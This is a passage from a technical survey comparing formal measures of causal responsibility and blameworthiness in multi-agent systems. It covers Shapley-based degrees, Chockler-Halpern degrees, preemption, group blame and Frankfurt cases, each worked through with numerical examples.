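When either match is enough to start the fire, both measures give each arsonist a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but only by coincidence. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 because one other change would make an arsonist decisive, whereas the Shapley measure divides responsibility equally between the two arsonists, who could have prevented the fire together.

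Chockler and Halpern's degree is more useful for measuring how well a system tolerates faults, a use they suggest, and the Shapley measure is more useful for dividing a cost. If any one of three components can keep a system running, each has a Chockler-Halpern degree of 1/3, and the system survives the failure of any two. If the system needs all three, each has a degree of 1, and a single failure would stop it. The Shapley measure gives 1/3 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. But if three people have to pay for damage that each could have prevented, charging them by Chockler and Halpern's degree would collect three times the cost, while the Shapley measure would charge each of them a third.

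Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility ignores how many different sets of changes would make an agent decisive. An example adapted from Baier and colleagues shows why this matters. A prisoner dies if guard 3 fires a loaded gun, or if guard 1 loads another gun and guard 2 fires it. All three guards do their part. Each would become decisive after one change by another guard, so each has a degree of 1/2. The Shapley measure gives guard 3 a degree of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each. This seems better, because guard 3 can kill the prisoner alone, while guards 1 and 2 need each other.

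We can still tell from the coalition values whether an agent was decisive. The agent's contribution when it joins last, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, is 1 for each supporter after a 6–5 vote and 0 after an 11–0 vote. Reporting this contribution next to the Shapley share would show both how the total is divided among the agents and whether the agent alone could have prevented the outcome.

### A rock that arrives first

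Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. Suzy's throw fails the but-for test, because without it the bottle would still have broken. Yet most people would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the equation is the same as for the forest fire, and both throws are causes. Halpern points out that this model is the same whether Suzy's rock arrives first or both rocks arrive together. We therefore add a variable for each rock, representing whether it hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, and Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's hasn't already hit.

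Suzy's throw is now a cause, because if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle shatters only if Suzy throws. Billy's throw is not a cause. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have depended on his throw, but the definition also requires the bottle to shatter in that case when the variable for his rock hitting is returned to its actual value, "did not hit". The bottle would survive, because neither rock would hit it.

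The degree of responsibility also depends on the model. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 in the simple model and 1 in the model that includes hits. They also consider a version in which Billy's aim is perfect, which rules out the case where he throws and misses when Suzy doesn't throw. Suzy's degree is then 1/2 again, although Billy's is still 0. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage, because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

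For the Shapley measure, let Suzy's rock arrive at step 1 and Billy's at step 2.

| Coalition | Broken within 1 step | Broken within 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy | 1 | 1 |
| Billy | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With a horizon of one step, Suzy's degree is 1 and Billy's is 0. With a horizon of two, each has a degree of 1/2, because either throw guarantees that the bottle breaks in time. Mu and Najib's yes-or-no definition also counts both as responsible at two steps.

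Setting the horizon to the step at which the outcome occurred fixes this example, but in some cases no horizon gives the responsibility to Suzy alone. Suppose Suzy's rock knocks Billy's aside in the air and then breaks the bottle at step 2, when Billy's would otherwise have broken it at step 1. Within one step, the bottle doesn't break under the profile, so both degrees are 0. Within two steps, either throw alone guarantees a broken bottle, so both degrees are 1/2.

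The result is harder to accept if Billy waits, planning to throw at step 2 only if the bottle is still standing. Suzy breaks it, so he never throws. The coalition values are the same as in the table, so Billy's degree of responsibility at two steps is still 1/2. He gets half the responsibility because of what he would have done, although he did nothing to break the bottle.

Baier and colleagues defend equal shares in the original case. They object that the structural definition singles out Suzy by using a scenario in which Billy throws and misses, which Billy could not have chosen. They compare the case to two assassins who independently shoot the same person, and argue that we would hold both responsible whichever bullet arrived first. But our judgement of the assassins may depend on what they intended as well as on what they caused. The structural definition is better for identifying what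 broke the bottle. The Shapley measure is useful for preventing another breakage, because it identifies whose strategies would have had to change for the bottle to stay whole.

### Groups that could have prevented the outcome

Baier and colleagues assign forward, strategic and causal responsibility to groups of agents before dividing it among individuals. A group can be strategically responsible if it could have guaranteed avoiding the outcome from some point along the way, even if not from the start. For causal responsibility, they hold fixed both the other agents' strategies and the results of chance events. In every case the group must be minimal. To find an agent's share, they give a coalition the value 1 if it contains a responsible group and 0 otherwise, then calculate the agent's Shapley value.

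A group is forward responsible if and only if it contains a strategically responsible group for every course of events that ends in the outcome, and no smaller group inside it does. This assumes that agents don't forget what they knew or did. Every strategically responsible group contains a causally responsible one, because a group that can guarantee avoiding the outcome can also avoid it given the strategies the others actually follow.

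In a secret vote, a voter's causal share can differ from their forward and strategic shares. Suppose a candidate wins 7–4. Any six voters could have guaranteed the opposite result, so all 11 voters have a forward and strategic share of 1/11, including the four who voted against the winner. Only the seven supporters have causal responsibility, because any two of them could have changed the result by switching sides, while the opponents could not have changed it. Each supporter's causal share is therefore 1/7. Baier and colleagues' paper gives 1/4, but the shares would then add up to 7/4 instead of 1.

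Baier and colleagues prove that when we translate a structural model into a game, causal responsibility is the but-for test applied to groups. As before, let $w(B)$ be the risk that group $B$ could have removed while everyone else kept to the profile. If the outcome occurred and no chance was involved, $w(B)$ is 1 when $B$ could have prevented the outcome and 0 otherwise. Baier and colleagues divide this same function to assign causal responsibility. Since Shapley shares based on $w$ equal those based on $v$, their causal shares in this case equal Mu and Najib's degrees. When either match is enough, neither arsonist passes the but-for test alone, but the pair does, so each gets 1/2.

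Because the other agents keep their strategies but can act differently, an agent can also be responsible for its influence on them. In another of Baier and colleagues' examples, three accident victims each need help from a different person, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Only the first helps. If the other three would not have helped whatever anyone else did, each has a causal share of 1/3 for the resulting death. If instead the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone alone, while the second and fourth could have done so only together. The third's share is then 2/3, and the second and fourth get 1/6 each.

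Holding strategies fixed can also rule out a cause that the structural definition includes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who is the bodyguard's friend adds poison only because the antidote is already there. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so Baier and colleagues don't hold the bodyguard alone causally responsible for the person's survival. All versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count the antidote as a cause, because they allow us to hold the poisoning fixed and remove only the antidote. The game-based answer seems better here, since the danger existed only because of the supposed rescue.

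### One run instead of a profile

Actual causation concerns what happened on one occasion, whereas a strategy profile covers everything that might have happened. If vehicle 1 always brakes at the icy junction and vehicle 2 never does, vehicle 2's degree under this profile is 0.08, the amount by which its braking would have reduced the risk.

Now suppose that the vehicles did crash. Vehicle 1 braked, so it must have slid, and the crash was certain unless vehicle 2 stopped. If vehicle 2 had braked, it would still have slid with probability 0.6, so braking would have cut the risk on this occasion from 1 to 0.6, a reduction of 0.4. This is consistent with the average reduction of 0.08, because vehicle 2's braking matters only when vehicle 1 slides, which happens one time in five, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08.

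To calculate the second figure, we must work out which chance events occurred. Halpern recommends keeping the equations deterministic and putting chance into background variables, whose values come from outside the model. At the junction, each vehicle has its own background variable, which determines whether it would slide if it braked. We use the record to update the probabilities of these variables, then change vehicle 2's action and recompute the outcome. The record shows that vehicle 1 would slide. Vehicle 2 didn't brake, so the record doesn't show whether it would slide, and that probability stays at 0.6.

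The figure of 0.4 is also the probability that vehicle 2's failure to brake was a but-for cause. Braking would have prevented the crash if vehicle 2 had then stopped, but not if it had slid.

We can apply the Shapley formula to a single run in the same way. The members of a coalition repeat their actual actions, the others brake, and we use the updated probabilities. If each vehicle brakes half the time, a crash can happen in four ways.

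| What happened | Probability | Degree of vehicle 1 | Degree of vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither braked | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Only vehicle 1 braked, and it slid | 0.05 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Only vehicle 2 braked, and it slid | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both braked, and both slid | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all runs, with 0 if there is no crash | | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The averages equal the degrees for the profile. An investigator who knows the strategies and that there was a crash, but not who braked, can divide the averages by 0.48, the probability of a crash, to get expected degrees of about 0.58 for vehicle 1 and 0.17 for vehicle 2. If the investigator also learns that only vehicle 1 braked, they should replace these values with 0 for vehicle 1 and 0.4 for vehicle 2.

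The concurrent stochastic game does not contain enough information for this calculation. It gives a crash probability of 0.2 if only vehicle 1 brakes and 0.12 if both do, but not whether the crashes in the first case would also have occurred in the second. If they overlap as much as possible, 0.12 of the 0.2 would still have occurred, so braking by vehicle 2 would have prevented a crash with probability 0.4. If they don't overlap at all, it would have prevented the crash with probability 1. To get 0.4, we have to assume that whether vehicle 1 slides doesn't depend on what vehicle 2 does. This assumption about the mechanism is reasonable for vehicles approaching from different roads, but the transition probabilities don't imply it.

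Baier and colleagues' definition requires a similar decision. They treat chance as an extra player, called Nature, and hold its moves in the actual run fixed. If Nature decides whether each vehicle would slide before the vehicles choose, vehicle 2 is fully responsible when braking would have stopped it and not responsible when it would have slid. If Nature moves only after the vehicles choose, the actual run contains no move for the case in which vehicle 2 brakes. Vehicle 2 might then have slid if it had braked, so it could not have guaranteed avoiding the crash and bears no causal responsibility.

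### Turning causal models into games

*Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) builds a game from a structural model, so that the game represents what agents can choose and the model supplies the mechanism that a game leaves out. It divides the variables that the model explains into agent variables, each controlled by one agent, and environment variables. Agents whose variables depend on those of others move later. An agent's action sets the value of its variable, and the model's equations then determine the environment variables.

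In their example, a distracted driver and an automatic assistant jointly control a car with an obstacle ahead. A detector signals the obstacle and the assistant brakes, which prevents a collision. In the game, the driver and the detector move first, at the same time, and the assistant moves second. Each of the three agents has two actions, so the game can end in eight ways. If every agent follows its equation, the car stops. If the detector doesn't signal and the others follow their equations, the assistant doesn't brake and the car hits the obstacle. The detector's signal is therefore a but-for cause of avoiding the collision, and so is the assistant's braking.

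Kerkhove and colleagues state that a group's actions are a but-for cause of an outcome if and only if the group had a strategy to prevent the outcome while the others followed their equations. The "if" direction needs a correction because a cause has to be minimal. The driver and the detector together could have caused a collision if the detector had stayed silent and the driver had driven on. But their two actions together are not a cause of avoiding the collision, because the detector's signal is a cause on its own. The result holds if we consider only the minimal groups that could have changed the outcome.

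They also prove a result for the modified structural definition, in which we may hold some variables at their actual values. The group then needs a strategy in a game that keeps those variables fixed. This is where the two accounts of Suzy and Billy differ. Suzy could not have saved the bottle in the ordinary game, because Billy would have broken it, but she could have saved it in the game where Billy's rock always misses. Baier and colleagues object to holding this variable fixed because it belongs to the environment and so corresponds to no agent's choice. The result does not help us find causes in a game, because we must already know which variables to hold fixed.

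The construction covers only models without chance or circular dependence, and each game describes a single setting of the background variables. Kerkhove expects that extending it to models with chance will be difficult, partly because this requires a different kind of game and because many probabilistic models have variables with infinitely many values.

We can do this calculation by hand for the junction. The four possible settings differ in which vehicles would slide, and each gives a game without chance. Two settings remain possible after vehicle 1 has braked and slid. Vehicle 2 would also have slid with probability 0.6, in which case nobody could have prevented the crash. Otherwise, with probability 0.4, it would have stopped, so its failure to brake was a but-for cause. Averaging over the two games, weighted by these probabilities, gives 0.4 again.

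Averaging works at the junction because braking is the safest action in every setting. On the narrow road, two vehicles each pick a side at random, and the background variables include these choices. In every setting that leads to a collision, vehicle 1 could have avoided it by picking the other side. It could therefore have removed a risk of 0.5 on average, but only if it knew which side vehicle 2 would pick. Without that knowledge, changing only its own strategy would not have lowered the risk. A probabilistic version of these games would have to specify which chance events the agents can know about when they choose.

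## What blame requires beyond causal contribution

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, describe an accident in which Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and the lorry behind him, which was too heavy to stop in time, smashed into his car. In their model, the vehicles collide if and only if the uncle brakes, whatever the lorry driver does. A coalition therefore has the value 1 if it contains the uncle and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley measure gives the uncle a degree of responsibility of 1 and the lorry driver 0.

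Most of us would hesitate to blame the uncle that much. He was trying to obey the law, he didn't want a collision, and he may not have realised that the lorry couldn't stop. Jiang and Naumov suspect that he should have, since he was a nuclear physicist. The degree of 1 correctly measures his causal contribution, and Mu and Najib don't claim that it measures anything more. They leave moral responsibility aside because they consider it extremely complex and see no consensus about it. Others have tried to formalise parts of it, mainly by adding what the agent believed and intended, and what it would have had to sacrifice to act differently.

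### Beliefs and costs

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define a degree of blameworthiness for a single agent. It compares the agent's action $a$ with each alternative $a'$. The first ingredient is how much more likely the outcome was under $a$, according to the agent's beliefs before acting:

$$\delta_{a,a'}=\max\bigl(0,\;P_a(\text{outcome})-P_{a'}(\text{outcome})\bigr)$$

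Here $P_a(\text{outcome})$ is the probability that the agent gives to the outcome if it does $a$. The second ingredient is the expected cost $c$ of each action, which may include effort, danger and distress. The degree of blameworthiness is

$$db(a)=\max_{a'}\;\delta_{a,a'}\cdot\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(a')-c(a),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

where $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The fraction is 1 if the alternative would have cost no more than what the agent did, and it falls towards 0 as the extra cost approaches $N$. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, $\delta$ is 1, but the fraction can be close to 0, so Bob is hardly blameworthy for letting Tom die.

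Suppose vehicle 1 doesn't brake at the icy junction and believes vehicle 2 will brake with probability $q$. If we ignore costs, vehicle 1's blameworthiness is $0.8(1-0.4q)$. This is 0.8 if it is sure that vehicle 2 won't brake, and 0.48 if it is sure that vehicle 2 will. If it thinks the two equally likely, its blameworthiness is 0.64, which is also its Shapley degree when neither vehicle brakes. Likewise, if vehicle 2 thinks vehicle 1 is equally likely to brake or not, its blameworthiness equals its Shapley degree of 0.24. With two agents, the Shapley value averages an agent's contributions with equal weights, as an agent would if it had no idea what the other would do.

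Now suppose vehicle 2 is carrying a patient to hospital and is sure vehicle 1 won't brake. Braking vehicle 2 would reduce the risk by 0.4. If the delay costs 5 and $N$ is 10, vehicle 2's blameworthiness is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If $N$ is 100, it is 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat $N$ as a judgement about how much cost should excuse, so two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the blame.

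Because the formula takes the maximum over the alternatives, an alternative other than the safest one can determine the agent's blameworthiness. The health adviser who prescribes treatment A could have lowered the patient's risk by 0.45 with treatment C or by 0.25 with treatment B. Suppose C would have cost 80 more than A, B would have cost 10 more, and $N$ is 100. Failing to prescribe C then counts for 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09, and failing to prescribe B counts for 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The adviser's blameworthiness is the larger of these, 0.225, which is half the attributable value.

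An agent's own beliefs can be a poor standard for blame. A drunk driver may honestly think he is safe to drive, and a doctor may think a drug is harmless because he was too lazy to read the warning. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge them by the beliefs they should have had. Their formula accepts whichever probabilities we choose, so we have to decide what people should have known when we set those probabilities.

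Praise needs a different comparison. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob has a degree of 1 for Tom's survival, because Bob could have shot him. Similarly, careful drivers got credit for arriving safely only if we assumed they might otherwise have tried to crash. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare a praiseworthy action only with a default, which is usually doing nothing. If driving on is the default and vehicle 2 doesn't brake, vehicle 1 deserves praise of at least 0.8 for braking, because braking raises the chance of safe passage from 0 to 0.8.

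They also want to give more praise for costlier actions without exceeding 1, but their formula doesn't achieve this. For an action $a$ that costs more than the default $a_0$, they propose

$$\delta+(1-\delta)\,\frac{M-c(a_0)+c(a)}{M}$$

where $M$ plays the role of $N$. The fraction is always above 1, so the total is too whenever $\delta$ is below 1. If braking costs a tenth of $M$ more than driving on, vehicle 1's praise is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 1.02. Dropping the first $M$ in the numerator gives 0.82, which is probably what they meant.

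### Intention

Blameworthiness in this sense doesn't depend on what the agent intended. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome.

The vehicles at the junction drive on to save time. They would have even more reason to drive on if it didn't affect the risk of a crash, so they don't intend to crash. A driver who wants a crash to claim on the insurance would brake if driving on made a crash no more likely. The Shapley measure gives this driver the same degree of responsibility as one who drives on to save time, because it depends on their strategies and not on their reasons.

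The simple test fails when an agent has two aims. Suppose Louis plants a bomb to kill both Rufus and Sibella, but would have planted it to kill just one of them. He would still plant it if the other were going to die anyway, so the test implies that he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for a smallest set of outcomes that, if already settled, would leave him no reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intended both.

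What counts as intended can also depend on how we model the situation. In one version of the trolley problem, pulling a lever sends a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before it can kill five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, they intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

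### Knowing which strategy works

An agent may have been able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) counts an agent as blamable only if the outcome occurred and the agent knew how to prevent it.

*Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference between causal contribution and blame with an example in which four leaders visit a king, each with a pill. North's contains 1 gram of poison and East's 3 grams, while West's contains 3 grams of an antidote and South's 5 grams. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 grams of either left over in the king's wine will kill him. North and East go first. West and South follow without seeing what anyone else has done. All four drop their pills into the wine, and the 4 grams of antidote left over kill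 the king.

Given what the others did, either West or South could have saved the king by keeping his pill. North and East could not have saved him even together, because without their poison the wine would have contained 8 grams of antidote. If we hold the leaders' strategies fixed, the Shapley measure therefore gives West and South 1/2 each and the two poisoners nothing.

But West had no way of knowing that he should keep his pill. If South had kept his, the 4 grams of poison would have killed the king unless West dropped the antidote in. Whatever South did, one of West's two options would have saved the king, but West didn't know which.

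Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore consider only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action in situations that an agent can't tell apart. A group is responsible if it had a uniform strategy that guaranteed the king's survival whatever the others did, and no smaller group within it had one. No leader could have guaranteed this alone. West and South could have done so together, with West dropping his pill and South keeping his, which is safe for any amount of poison that might be in the wine. The other responsible groups are North with South, East with South, and North with East and West. The Shapley value gives South 1/2 and the other three leaders 1/6 each.

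This still doesn't guarantee that the agents knew what to do. Suppose a woman could save some papers from a fire by opening a safe, but she doesn't know which of two codes is correct and has time to try only one. "Enter the first code" is a uniform strategy because it prescribes the same action whichever code is correct. Yazdanpanah and colleagues' definition requires only that the strategy would have worked from the actual situation. Under that definition, if the first code happens to be correct, she is responsible for failing to guess it. Gladyshev and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the members knew which strategy would work.

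Under this requirement, she bears no blame, even if she tried neither code. With Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's probabilities, her blameworthiness for the loss is 0.5 (ignoring costs), because trying a code would have halved the risk. This seems a better answer, since she had an obvious way to improve the odds.

### What a group could have arranged

Individual blameworthiness can be very low when many people contribute to the same harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman believes that at least 10 others almost certainly will, so each overfishes, and the fish die out. A fisherman makes a difference only if exactly nine others overfish, which each thought very unlikely. Each one's blameworthiness is therefore close to 0, and we can't call their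 beliefs unreasonable, because they were true.

The Shapley measure gives each fisherman 1/100, since any 10 of them are enough to kill the fish, which all 100 together could have saved. But it assumes the fishermen could have coordinated. If no two of them spoke the same language, Friedenberg and Halpern would assign very little blame to anyone.

They therefore include the cost of coordination. Instead of comparing two actions, they compare the probabilities the group actually faced, $E_1$, with probabilities it could have brought about, $E_2$, for example by installing sensors or imposing fines. For a group $A$, the degree of blameworthiness is

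$$gb(A)=\max_{E_2}\;\max\bigl(0,\;P_{E_1}(\text{outcome})-P_{E_2}(\text{outcome})\bigr)\cdot\frac{N-\max\bigl(c(A,E_2)-c(A,E_1),\,0\bigr)}{N}$$

The cost $c(A,E_2)$ covers both arranging the cooperation and carrying it out, and the maximum includes only alternatives that $A$ could have arranged at finite cost. Friedenberg and Halpern then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blameworthiness among its members.

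This removes a difficulty with the narrow road example, where two vehicles each pick a side at random and collide with probability 0.5. Mu and Najib's measure gives each vehicle 0.25 even if they have no way to agree on a side. In Friedenberg and Halpern's version, the group's blameworthiness is 0 if agreement is impossible. If the vehicles could have agreed by radio at a cost of 1, and $N$ is 10, the group's blameworthiness is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Neither vehicle could have reached an agreement alone, so each gets half, 0.225.

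Friedenberg and Halpern give a larger example in which a seven-member committee votes on a bill that everyone thinks should pass. The bill needs four votes, but five members vote against it and it fails. In the base case, a member who voted no believed that each of the other six had a 60% probability of voting yes. She also believed that $n$ members could use social pressure to raise everyone else's probability of voting yes by $5n$ percentage points, at a cost of $100n$, and that changing her own vote would cost 2,000. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

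| Assumption | Whole committee | The member |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her own vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3 points per member | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| Others vote yes with probability 40% | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

All the figures for the whole committee follow if $N$ is 5,000. In the base case, pressure from all seven members costs 700 and raises the probability that the bill passes from 0.544 to 0.998, an increase of 0.453. Multiplying 0.453 by (5,000 − 700)/5,000 gives 0.390.

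If it becomes easier for the member to change her vote, she becomes more blameworthy but the committee does not, because its best plan is still to apply pressure and leave her vote alone. If pressure becomes less effective, the committee becomes less blameworthy, but the member becomes more blameworthy because changing her own vote matters more to the smaller groups she could have joined.

In the example, each row describes a different member's beliefs, so we can't add the degrees in the last column to get a total for the committee. To divide a bill for damages, we would have to judge all the members by one set of beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern suggest that these could be the beliefs that society considers reasonable.

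Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper, who compared a group's wrongdoing to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient is responsible for a definite share. Cooper would presumably reject efficiency. Courts sometimes avoid the problem by making each defendant liable for the full damage, but a defendant who pays can then try to recover some of the money from the others, which requires someone to decide the shares.

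### Blame for risks that come to nothing

Most definitions of responsibility for an outcome require that the outcome occurred. Gladyshev and colleagues drop this condition because the law punishes some people merely for creating a danger, for example by leaving a gun where a child can reach it.

The table applies their three standards to the health adviser, whose untreated patient has a 60% risk, and to the self-driving car. The threshold is 20% for the patient and 0.001% for the car.

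| Choice | Risk | Above the threshold | More than necessary | Increased | Attributable value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 55% | Yes | Yes | No | 0.45 |
| Treatment B | 30% | Yes | Yes | No | 0.20 |
| Treatment C | 10% | No | No | No | 0 |
| Car speeds up | 0.005% | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.00005 |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | No | Yes | No | 0.00001 |
| Car stops | 0% | No | No | No | 0 |

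The attributable value is positive exactly when the agent took more risk than necessary. It also reflects how much more, which makes that standard less harsh. Driving on at a steady speed and prescribing treatment A both fail the standard, but the attributable value for A is 45,000 times as large.

A small degree of blameworthiness for keeping a steady speed still suggests that the car did something slightly wrong. Including costs separates keeping speed from speeding up more clearly. Suppose that keeping its speed costs the car 1 more than speeding up, that stopping costs 9 more than speeding up, and that $N$ is 10. If the car speeds up, the alternative that counts most is keeping its speed, which would have reduced the risk by 0.00004, so its blameworthiness is 0.00004 × 0.9 = 0.000036. If it keeps its speed, the only safer alternative is stopping, which costs 8 more, so its blameworthiness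 is 0.00001 × 0.2 = 0.000002. Speeding up is now 18 times as blameworthy as keeping speed, compared with five times when we ignored costs.

The adviser is harder to judge. Prescribing treatment A doesn't increase the patient's risk, but the patient could reasonably complain that a much better treatment was available. Someone whose job is to reduce a risk should probably answer for how much of it they leave in place, whereas an ordinary driver shouldn't have to answer for every journey they could have avoided.

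### Responsibility without an alternative

All the measures described so far compare what an agent did with what it could have done, so they assign no responsibility for an inevitable outcome. Mu and Najib appeal to the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated this principle to argue against it, though Jiang and Naumov quote it as his definition of responsibility.

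In Frankfurt's example, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tell it, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. Black waits to see whether Jones will poison Smith's drink. If Jones doesn't, Black will give him a loaded gun and persuade him to shoot Smith. Jones poisons the drink for his own reasons, and Black never has to act. Smith would have died anyway, but it seems clear that Jones is responsible for killing him.

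Suppose that Black's persuasion would succeed with probability $p$. If we treat Black as part of the environment, Jones's degree of responsibility is $1-p$, which is 0 if Black is certain to succeed. If we treat Black as a second agent, the coalition value is 1 for Jones, $p$ for Black, 1 for both and 0 for neither, so the degrees are

$$D_{\text{Jones}}=1-\frac p2,\qquad D_{\text{Black}}=\frac p2$$

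If Black is certain to succeed, Jones and Black now each get a responsibility of 1/2. Jones therefore counts as responsible, but so does Black, even though he only waited, as Billy did when he held back his rock. It is hard to see why Jones's responsibility for the same poisoning should depend on whether we count Black as an agent.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that Jones's blameworthiness is 0 if Black is certain to succeed, although Jones still caused and intended the death. They defend this with the example of a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They find it reasonable not to blame him for the result if the army is certain to succeed. But they point out that success is never quite certain, so in practice the voter's blameworthiness would be small, not 0.

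This reply seems weaker for murder than for voting, but judging Jones by his beliefs can help. In many versions of the story, Jones doesn't know about Black, so he believes that Smith will live unless he poisons him. Given that belief, his blameworthiness is 1, however persuasive Black is. Frankfurt's case therefore counts more against measures based on what would really have happened than against measures based on what the agent expected. The difficulty remains if Jones knows that Black can't fail and poisons Smith anyway, because his blameworthiness is then 0 even by his own beliefs.

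A defender of alternatives could also describe the outcome more narrowly, as Smith's death by poison. Jones could have prevented that, even though he could not have prevented Smith's death, and his degree of responsibility for it is 1. Frankfurt's supporters can answer that we blame Jones for killing Smith, not just for his choice of method.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues discuss a different version, in which medication or an implanted device actually makes someone shoot. They say this person is not responsible, because he had no strategy to avoid shooting. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Frankfurt, whose example depends on Black never having to interfere.

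### Nobody responsible, or several

Under the principle of alternative possibilities, a group can also make a harmful decision for which no one is responsible. Jiang and Naumov hold an agent responsible if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap occurs if the outcome happens and no agent is responsible, and diffusion occurs if more than one agent is.

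In one of their examples, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible and can blame each other, which is diffusion. In another, a prisoner can be spared execution only if both a clemency board and the governor support it, and neither does. Neither alone could have saved the prisoner, so there is a responsibility gap. The Shapley measure gives each party 1/2 in both examples, as it did on the dry road and in the blocked lane. It therefore always assigns someone responsibility for an avoidable harm, but it doesn't distinguish a gap from diffusion.

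The order in which agents decide can affect whether there is a responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles arrive at a dance competition where a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. They choose separately and turn up in red, white and blue. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If they choose in turn and can see the earlier choices, the results are as follows.

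| Order of choosing | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann | Neither |

If each dancer wears the same colour whatever the others have chosen, the Shapley measure gives each of them 1/3 in every row. It assumes that free agents can coordinate, so their shares don't depend on who could see what. Yet Ann seems more blameworthy when she chooses last, because she has seen both men's costumes and can match either one.

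Changing the order in which agents act doesn't always close a gap. If the clemency board decides first, it can't make the governor agree, and the governor can't overrule the board's refusal. A fixed order also can't remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once, because an agent who could have prevented the outcome without seeing the others' choices can still prevent it when the agents act in turn.

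Jiang and Naumov also ask how hard it is to check a decision procedure for these faults when each agent acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula describes which combinations of choices are acceptable. Ruling out gaps means showing that for every bad result, there is an agent with an action that would have prevented it for all later choices. This pattern of "for every", "there is" and "for all" puts the problem in the class $\Pi_3$, and they prove that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Ruling out diffusion needs only a "for every" followed by a "there is", and is as hard as any problem in the class $\Pi_2$, which is believed to be easier. Surprisingly, ruling out both faults together is also a $\Pi_2$ problem, so it is believed to be easier than ruling out gaps alone.

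### How people judge

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare their definitions with several experiments. Fiery Cushman found in 2008 that people's judgements of how wrong an action was depended largely on what the agent believed and intended, while their judgements of how much punishment it deserved also depended on what the agent caused.

These findings suggest that people wouldn't use a single number both to judge wrongness and to decide on a punishment. A degree based on a strategy profile is closer to a judgement of wrongness because it doesn't depend on whether the vehicles crashed, although it leaves out beliefs and intentions. The degree for the particular run may be more relevant to punishment. For vehicle 2, that degree is 0.4 if only vehicle 1 brakes and they crash, and 0 if they get through safely.

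In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran other experiments using the trolley problem. Participants were more likely to think it permissible to pull the lever and kill the person on the side track when there were more people on the main track. When only one person was on the main track, participants found it more acceptable to save him if he was the agent's brother than if he was a stranger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take this as evidence that people consider how much an agent values the possible outcomes, a factor the Shapley measure does not include.

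None of these results shows whether people would blame vehicle 1 more than vehicle 2 because it had better brakes, as Mu and Najib's intuition suggests. To test that, we would have to vary the brakes while keeping beliefs, intentions and costs the same. Friedenberg and Halpern planned related experiments on whether people blame a group less when coordination seems difficult, and whether they blame a member more when that member could have contributed more to a better outcome.

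## Computing and estimating the degrees

So far we could work out the degrees by hand, because the examples had few agents and it was usually obvious how to prevent the harm. Larger games need a procedure. Mu and Najib compute an agent's degree by finding the coalition values one by one and combining them with the Shapley formula.

Most of the work is in finding the coalition values. Once the members of coalition $A$ keep to their strategies, only the free agents have choices left. They all want to prevent the outcome, so we can treat them as a single decision-maker that picks an action for each of them. We then work backwards from the last step, a method known as backward induction. Let $V_A^j(s)$ be the lowest probability of the outcome when the game is in state $s$ with $j$ steps left. With no steps left, it is 1 if the outcome has occurred and 0 if it hasn't. Otherwise it is

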